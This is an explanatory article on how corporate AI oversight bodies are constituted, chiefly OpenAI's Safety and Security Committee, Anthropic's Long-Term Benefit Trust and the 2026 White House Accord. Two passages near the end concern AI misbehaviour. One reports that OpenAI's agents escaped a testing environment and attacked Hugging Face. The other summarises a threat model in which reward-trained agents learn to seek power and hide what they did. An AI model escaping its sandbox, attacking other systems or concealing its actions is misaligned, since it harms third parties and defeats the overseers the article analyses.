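# Formal powers and information access of corporate AI oversight bodies

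## What is a corporate AI oversight body?

A corporate AI oversight body is a committee, trust, panel or council that checks a company's decisions about artificial intelligence and is separate from the managers who make those decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that rules on disputes over what users may post. Some of these bodies can stop a product, while others can only offer an opinion.

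Companies have given fairly similar reasons for creating these bodies. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon, at a time when the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI developers. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and conditions, but members of the public who would suffer from, say, a national security disaster have no contract with it, so they cannot charge it for the risk. Regulators have also played a part. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made oversight by the SSC's chair, the computer scientist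 Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to adopt a new business structure.

### Who normally decides

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so this section starts with Delaware law. The chief executive officer (CEO) and the managers under them make day-to-day decisions, such as what to build, whom to hire and when to launch. They answer to the board of directors, which hires the CEO and can dismiss them. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise.

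A board can delegate part of its work to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may use the board's full authority within the limits that the board or the bylaws set, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A board committee could therefore be a strong body for safety oversight.

Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and vote on some major transactions. They do not run the business, and a law text on Open Casebook describes their rights to oversee its operations as "attenuated". However, the certificate of incorporation may give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and Anthropic's trust relies on such a right. Only a vote of that class can remove those directors without cause.

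Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the corporation's interests rather than their own, and a duty of care, to make decisions with adequate information. According to Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, directors should read what management gives them critically, but need to review only what is material to their decision. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A conscientious director can therefore meet the legal standard and still know little about an AI model beyond what managers chose to report.

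### Public benefit corporations, nonprofit parents and purpose trusts

Three less familiar legal forms recur among AI companies.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business.

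The balancing duty gives directors more discretion than it removes. An informed director without a conflict of interest satisfies it as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

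A recent case shows how much latitude this leaves. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a claim by current and former stockholders of a PBC in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must generally seek the best price reasonably available, but the judge concluded that this rule does not govern PBC directors' conduct. The judge did not decide whether courts should still scrutinise such sales more closely, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded facts that would overcome the statutory protection. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance commentary *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) adds that the court suggested the directors' process would have survived closer scrutiny anyway.

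A PBC's board is legally protected if it gives up some revenue for the sake of safety, but it faces little outside legal pressure to do so. Anthropic similarly explained that it wanted a trust as well because PBC status permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that controls a for-profit company, typically by choosing its directors. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example in AI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Its control comes from special voting and governance rights rather than the size of its shareholding, which was 26% when the company restructured in October 2025, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft.

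The third form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property on behalf of beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes such a trust valid even though no identifiable person benefits from it, and allows a person appointed by the trust's terms to enforce it. Anthropic's LTBT is a purpose trust whose purpose mirrors the company's.

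### Four kinds of oversight body

An advisory panel is an oversight body whose advice the company is free to ignore. OpenAI announced one on mental health in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), where it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council's members later unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI has postponed the feature indefinitely but says it is still coming. The council's opposition may have contributed to the delay, but the council had no power to require one.

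A board committee consists of directors, so it can exercise the board's authority over whatever the board assigns to it. OpenAI's SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and O'Brien reports that the committee can halt the release of a new AI system it finds unsafe.

Trusts and parent organizations that appoint directors oversee a company indirectly, through its board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, from the company's revised prospectus for its stock-market listing, that Anthropic's LTBT holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the powers in the prospectus do not include dismissing the CEO directly. Trustees who believed a model was too dangerous to release would thus need to persuade the directors or replace them with others who would act.

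Finally, an independent tribunal sits outside the company's chain of command and decides individual cases. For example, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can appeal to the Oversight Board, whose decisions on content bind Meta.

One company can have several oversight bodies. OpenAI has an advisory panel, a board committee and a parent that appoints directors. People can also move from one company's oversight body to another's. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), had joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

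### One model, from training to release

The actions an overseer can usefully take depend on when it gets involved. A company building a new large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, goes through a fairly standard set of stages, though their order varies between companies and they overlap.

The company first commits computing power, data and staff, and then trains the model, often over weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. An overseer could step in before any of this begins, for instance by insisting on stronger protection against theft of the weights, or ask for a pause partway through. To do either sensibly, it would need to know how capable the managers expect the model to be, how they plan to protect it, and which early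 results would make them stop.

Employees usually use the model before the public does. They may have it write software, run experiments, or act as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with access to the company's computer systems. This internal use can already cause harm. In his interview with O'Brien, Kolter said an agent might read malicious text on the internet and accidentally leak data, and he also named the security of model weights as a concern. An overseer could restrict internal use or allow it only with monitoring. It would need to know which teams have the model, what permissions they have given it, and what has gone wrong so far. A body whose authority starts only at public release cannot impose these limits and might not even know that the model exists.

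Capability tests, or model evaluations, come next, although many companies start them during training. Some measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. In others, known as red-teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than it may look, because the testers may have had less time or worse tools than a determined attacker would. An overseer could ask for more tests or bring in outside testers. It would need to know which version of the model the staff tested, for how long, whether the safeguards were switched on, and whether any results conflicted, all of which a one-line report that the model passed would leave out.

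The company then applies its safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. These rules are usually conditional. For example, if tests indicate that a model could seriously help a would-be bioterrorist, the company must have certain filters and security measures in place before it proceeds. Somebody has to judge whether a borderline result crosses the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and an overseer could dispute either judgment. To do so, it would need the managers' conclusion, the underlying test results, evidence that the safeguards work, and an account of any disagreement among the staff. It would also want to know whether managers had recently changed the framework, since a company can comply with its rules by loosening them.

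The last step is public release. The company may start with a small group of customers, open the model to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can later restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied. An overseer could block the release, delay it or attach conditions. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. The overseer needs to know which problems remain unsolved and who will have access, and it needs this information far enough before the launch to act on it.

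An overseer still needs information after launch, since millions of users will try things that the testers did not. Some of the harms on Kolter's list, such as effects on people's mental health, may become visible only once a product is widely used. The overseer could then press for new restrictions or a withdrawal, but only if somebody tells it about the incidents.

The authority to intervene in a company's AI decisions and the knowledge needed to use it may not belong to the same people. A committee might be entitled to stop a release but rely on the managers who want that release for information about the risks, while an adviser might see every test result but have no vote. Economists call the gap between what managers know and what their overseers know an information asymmetry. It tends to be wide in AI companies, where the evidence is technical and can change within days. Any description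 of an oversight body should therefore cover both the decisions it can make and the information it can get.

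## What powers can an oversight body hold, and what makes them enforceable?

An oversight body's powers can range from only answering the company's questions to choosing the company's directors. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest. Two of its examples come from outside the AI industry: German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, and institutional review boards, the ethics committees that review research on human subjects in the United States.

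| Power | What the company must do | What it can still do | A body that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice when asked | Nothing | Choose the questions and ignore the answers | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI |
| Right to be consulted | Inform the body and hear its views before deciding | Go ahead as planned | German works councils, on the use of AI at work |
| Recommendation that needs a reply | Respond, usually in public | Decline and give reasons | Meta's Oversight Board, on Meta's general policies |
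| Power to delay | Wait for a set time or until it meets a condition | Go ahead afterwards | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
| Veto or approval right | Stop if the body objects, or wait until it agrees | Revise the plan and try again | The SSC (veto); institutional review boards (approval right) |
| Binding decision | Carry out the decision | Keep the general rule behind the case | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
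| Power to appoint and remove directors | Accept the body's choice of directors | Carry on until the directors intervene | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT); the OpenAI Foundation |

A right to be consulted lets the body give its views before the company decides. A German employer that plans to bring AI into its working procedures has to tell the works council in good time and discuss the effects on staff, but can then go ahead over the council's objections. The council has a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees, which the employer cannot introduce without the council's agreement or an arbitration ruling. A duty to reply applies after the body has made a recommendation. Meta may reject the Oversight Board's policy recommendations, but it has to answer them publicly, so outsiders can at least criticise its reasons.

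The strength of a power to delay depends on who decides when the delay ends. If a committee can hold a model for only 30 days, managers can wait until the period ends. If the committee can hold the model until it considers the safeguards good enough, it has nearly a veto. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has described requesting delays until the company meets certain mitigations, which sounds more like a veto, although the word "request" leaves some doubt.

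A veto and an approval right can both stop a release, but they differ in what happens when the committee doesn't respond. Suppose managers plan to release a model on Friday and send the committee the test results on Thursday night. A committee with a veto has to object by Friday or the release goes ahead. A committee with an approval right can finish reading while the managers wait. Managers therefore have a reason to send information early under an approval right, and may gain from sending it late under a veto. Institutional review boards hold approval rights. If a study needs a board's review under the federal rules, researchers cannot begin until the board approves it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal.

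A veto can only stop something, while a body that makes binding decisions can also order the company to act. The Oversight Board does this when it tells Meta to restore a post. An AI company could give a committee a similar power, for example to order more tests or the withdrawal of a model.

The right to appoint and remove directors comes last because directors can exercise all the other powers. It is also the slowest to use. Anthropic's LTBT could replace directors who wanted to go ahead with Friday's release, but the new directors would need time to learn the facts and act. A committee with a veto is probably stronger for one urgent decision, but the right to choose directors probably matters more over several years, since directors hire the CEO and can create or abolish the committee.

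### Advice without power

OpenAI has set up several advisory panels on different subjects. According to OpenAI's *Nonprofit commission report*, the company convened a commission in April 2025 to recommend how its philanthropy could address long-term systemic issues. The commission reached its own findings, but OpenAI chose the question, which did not concern the safety of its models.

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced another panel, to guide how it reviews and communicates mathematical results from its AI models. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that an internal model the company began training on 28 August went on to resolve more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians.

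The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is closer to product safety. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members at the launch in October 2025, and OpenAI has since listed six:

- David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health and development
- Mathilde Cerioli, who works on AI and children's cognitive and emotional development
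- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies online technology and mental health
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health
- David Mohr, who studies the use of technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician who led The California Endowment, a health foundation

OpenAI describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. It promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but mentions no right to see documents, receive a reply or publish an opinion.

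Some council members gave OpenAI practical advice while it was developing parental controls, before the council formally existed. OpenAI asked them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages.

ChatGPT's planned "Adult Mode" was a harder test because the council opposed something OpenAI wanted to launch. OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the protections, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that OpenAI kept working on the feature, and that its age checks at one point mistook underage users for adults about 12% of the time. Outlook Business'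 *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* mentions the faulty age checks alongside the advisers' warnings, and the age checks alone would have been reason enough for the later postponement.

In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

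There is still a reasonable case for panels without power. Managers may be more willing to show early, unflattering work to people who cannot block it, and the advisers can be blunt. One member of the well-being council warned OpenAI that it risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Engadget. Directors may be more guarded, because stockholders can sometimes obtain board minutes for use in a lawsuit.

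An advisory group can also be set up quickly. OpenAI announced its mathematics group 24 days after it began training the model that prompted the group's creation. A new board committee needs suitable directors, a board vote and agreed powers, and finding the directors alone could take more than 24 days.

Experts may also find an advisory role easier to accept, so a company can get help from specialists who would not join its board. A director takes on legal duties to the whole company and might have to give up conflicting work, but a university psychologist can advise on teenagers' use of chatbots without taking responsibility for the company's finances or leaving her job.

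These advantages depend on the company wanting the answer. OpenAI presumably wanted to know how to word a message to a worried parent. If a company already understands a risk and expects to make money by taking it, advisers can only try to persuade it, or resign and hope that people notice. A panel of respected experts could even do some harm if customers assume the experts approved a product they had opposed.

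### Where the power is written down

A veto is worth little if the managers it restrains can remove it. An oversight body's powers therefore depend on which document contains them, who can change that document and who can enforce it.

A press statement is the weakest basis for an oversight body's powers. It is public, but the company can replace it at any time, and outsiders generally cannot sue just because the company did not do what it announced. A misleading statement is riskier for the company because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies that covers such practices.

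An internal policy might be a board resolution, a committee's terms of reference or a safety framework. The board or senior managers who adopted it can usually amend it, and they also enforce it, for instance by disciplining staff. Companies publish some of these policies and keep others private. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

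When an oversight body's powers come from a contract, the company cannot change them alone, and the other party can sue if the company breaks the contract. The text is usually confidential. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most economically valuable work. The two companies could renegotiate that agreement without asking the panel or the public. People outside a contract usually cannot enforce it unless the parties intended to give them that right.

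Powers written into the corporate charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) are more secure than powers written only into the bylaws, the company's rules for running itself. Amending the charter normally requires both a board resolution and a stockholder vote. If a change would harm the rights of a class of stock, the holders of that class also vote separately, which helps protect arrangements such as the LTBT's Class T share. Stockholders can ask a court to enforce the charter, and anyone can get a copy from the state. A committee that exists only in the bylaws has less protection, because the board can often amend them alone and a private company need not publish them.

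A company that makes an agreement with a public authority needs the authority's consent to change the terms. The authority can enforce the agreement but members of the public usually cannot, so enforcement depends largely on whether the officials in office want to act. The text is often public. According to the *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI made 20 concessions in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The officials also required OpenAI to write its mission into its for-profit company's certificate of incorporation, according to the group's *November update*. This gives the commitment a second legal basis.

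Only a legislature can amend a statute, and it normally does so in public. Regulators and courts enforce statutes, and some statutes also let private people sue. A statute can cover companies that would never have volunteered. It may still be weak if few people can enforce it, as with a public benefit corporation's duty to consider the public.

The strength of an oversight body's power is separate from the security of its legal basis. For many uses of AI, a German works council has only a right to be consulted, but that right comes from a statute, so the employer can't revoke it and risks a fine of up to €10,000 for withholding the information. A safety committee might have a veto over every release, but under a resolution that the board can quickly repeal. The committee has far more influence than the works council as long as the board supports it, but may have none if the board turns against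 it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page, voluntary agreement. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

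1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and to prevent it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive the reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

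That last phrase gives the committee a goal but no specific powers to achieve it. Suppose the outside evaluator finds that the company cannot reliably detect when its AI agents break into other computer systems. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the wording doesn't entitle it to pause training or delay a release in the meantime. It would have only whatever authority the board had delegated to it.

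The outside check is also loosely defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Baker Botts notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies later agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies would form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees was softer, as each company would "aim to" have one meet by 31 January to review its compliance. The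 White House did not report that any company had set one up.

American law already requires a comparable committee for financial reporting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act and its implementing rules require companies listed on US stock exchanges, with limited exceptions, to have an audit committee of independent directors. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia all have one.

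Sarbanes-Oxley is much more specific than the Accord. It bars audit committee members from accepting consulting or advisory fees from the company, while the Accord calls for an "independent" committee but sets no equivalent test. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, and it can engage its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The Accord entitles the safety committee to receive the auditor's reports but leaves open who chooses the auditor. A manager who dislikes an auditor's findings might therefore be able to hire a more agreeable one the next year.

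The consequences of failing to set up a committee differ even more. If a company reached February 2027 without a safety committee, the White House could criticise it and the FTC might ask whether it had misled the public, but nobody could use the Accord to make it appoint one. A listed company without a proper audit committee would get a chance to correct the problem and could lose its listing if it didn't. It also couldn't end that duty by withdrawing a signature, as a company can with the Accord.

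The voluntary Accord has some advantages over a statute. It covers both listed and unlisted companies, and its signatories can update their standards as the technology changes without waiting for Congress. A statute also cannot guarantee competent oversight, since companies with properly constituted audit committees have still published false accounts. But a legal duty does guarantee that the committee exists and has certain powers, which the Accord does not.

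The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. But a federal statute does not seem close. Baker Botts reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation, while a new government task force considers whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable.

Some companies may not need to create a new committee, since they promised only to "designate" one. OpenAI could designate its SSC, although that is a committee of the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. Because the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether the SSC satisfies it.

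## What may OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee decide?

Formally, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that OpenAI's safety framework would allow. It can also demand extra safeguards, and OpenAI has agreed to give it a right to approve the for-profit company's actions on safety. The committee had none of these powers when it began in May 2024. Outsiders can't check how far these powers extend because OpenAI has not published the two documents that define them.

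### From advice to delays

*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, weeks after chief executive Sam Altman had dismantled the company's previous safety team. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led the committee: Altman; Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety decisions they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became the tenth member in June.

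The committee could only make recommendations. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and report to the full board, which would decide what to adopt. OpenAI promised to tell the public about the recommendations it adopted, but made no such promise about any it rejected.

One recommendation was to make the committee independent. Altman left it in September 2024 (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024), and Zico Kolter became chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would approve a new safety framework. It would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

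A delay with no fixed end came close to a veto, but the phrase "along with the full board" left it unclear whether the committee could impose one alone. Altman was still a director, so if the board shared the power, he would have had a say in whether to delay his own company's product.

### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had a say because both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". In May 2025, OpenAI told Bonta's office that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

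Both officials agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, lists these in numbered clauses, six of which matter most for the SSC.

Under Clause 8, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance against the public benefit. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and also covers the SSC's decisions.

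If delaying a model by a month would lose OpenAI many customers, clause 8 would bar the directors from counting the lost revenue as a reason to release it. They could still argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes money. Because directors can fairly easily recast an argument about revenue as one about the mission, the clause probably constrains them less than its wording suggests. Its effect also depends on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined.

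Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is more sceptical still. She compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests. Clause 8 is meant to prevent this, at least for one class of decisions.

Clause 9 keeps the SSC in the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, so the committee's members act for an organisation whose only duty is to the mission. Because a Foundation committee has no automatic authority over the staff of OpenAI Group, a separate company, the clause requires the two organisations to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security.

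The word "effective" might mean that the right has to work in practice, or that the committee gets something close to an approval right without formally voting on each release. The clause adds that the right should be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but the public knew little about that practice beyond the 2024 announcement.

Clause 11 is clearer, and lets the SSC require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, if tests put a model just below the framework's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, the committee could still block its release because it distrusted the tests. The clause also partly settles the doubt from 2024, since it gives this power to the committee without mentioning the full board.

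The SSC's authority is less well protected against later changes. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority but does not need his consent. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would arguably break the promise in clause 11 that it "will continue to have" that power, but smaller changes might require only a letter notifying the attorney general.

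The SSC has a veto under clause 11 and a promised approval right under clause 9. The approval right would protect the SSC better than the veto if managers told it about a release late.

Clause 10 gives the SSC's chair an observer seat on OpenAI Group's board. The chair cannot be a director there, but may attend every meeting of the board and its committees. He receives everything OpenAI Group regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about safety and security. The clause does not entitle him to see anything that managers keep from the directors.

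The other two clauses set deadlines. Under clause 14, the Foundation had one year to ensure that a second director, besides the SSC's chair, sat only on the Foundation's board. Clause 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

### Two unpublished documents

The Foundation's board defined the SSC's authority in a unanimous written consent, a decision that all the directors sign without meeting. The consent is dated 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. The memorandum quotes one line of it, on "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes. The rest could settle basic questions, such as how many members must agree to halt a release.

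The contract that grants the approval right is also unpublished. Clause 9 requires OpenAI to promptly give the attorney general a copy and any material amendments, so Bonta should know what it contains. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not disclosed anything about the right, including whether it was still in place. The coalition has asked the company to disclose the relevant wording and release the board consent.

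A stock-market listing might make the contract public, because US rules generally require companies to file their material contracts. Mint's *OpenAI had 'rough' first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. A listing could also involve new share classes and governance documents, and Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would remain in force after the listing.

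### Who can enforce the commitments

The California memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and neither can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a clause, so a judge would have to decide on the remedy. The attorney general also gets meetings twice a year with members of a Foundation board committee and quarterly with senior people from OpenAI Group.

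The Foundation could enforce the separate contract with OpenAI Group. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so the decision to sue would fall largely to people who also direct OpenAI Group. The SSC is a committee rather than a legal person, so it would probably need the Foundation's board to sue on its behalf.

Members of the public can only petition. The Economic Security Project publicised a letter in which a coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's structure and its adherence to the memorandum adequately guarded against conflicts of interest.

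Bonta has since sued OpenAI, though not for breach of the memorandum. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and brings claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

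He may have had practical reasons for this choice. The complaint seeks civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for. To prove a breach of clause 8, his office would also need evidence of what the directors had considered, but it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

California Attorney General Bonta said in 2025 that the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*). In his lawsuit, he now blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are still allegations, but they suggest that he no longer thinks the 2025 commitments are enough by themselves.

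### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI named Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the committee's four members in September 2024. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join them. If the original four all still serve, the committee has five members.

Three of those five would also be directors of OpenAI Group. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from late October 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter and Christiano sits on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* also notes that D'Angelo owns equity in Cerebras, an AI chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. That would not normally affect a decision about a model's safety, but it gives him a personal interest in OpenAI's growth.

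Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself from the center's model evaluations and from any of its work involving OpenAI, so that he doesn't judge the company for the government while overseeing it for the Foundation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he joined because he thinks AI companies could soon lose control of their systems. First, AI may become able to do all the work of AI research, perhaps within months or only after several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, and he thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can,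 which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these estimates were subjective.

He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices. His warning about loss of control later appeared verbatim in Bonta's complaint against OpenAI, which attributed it to "current and former employees".

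Christiano's appointment almost certainly satisfies clause 14. The Foundation's announcement makes clear that he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would have defeated the clause's purpose. The memorandum doesn't require this second observer seat, so OpenAI could presumably withdraw it.

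Clause 14 requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano was not, so under that reading one of the directors on both boards would have had to leave OpenAI Group's. Delaware's version is clearer. It requires at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that test. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met California's requirement, although it calls two directors out of 11 the bare minimum.

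### The first-year review

The coalition Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. In September 2026, the coalition compared each commitment in the agreements with what was publicly known. That review describes the situation before Christiano's appointment.

| Clause | Commitment | Verdict | Main reason |
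|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but the Hugging Face attack casts doubt on the company's priorities |
| 9 | The SSC has oversight and a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is secret |
| 10 | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board and observes OpenAI Group's | Presumed compliant | Kolter remains in the role |
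| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| 14 | A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| 17 | OpenAI Group publishes annual reports | To be determined | It had not yet published one |

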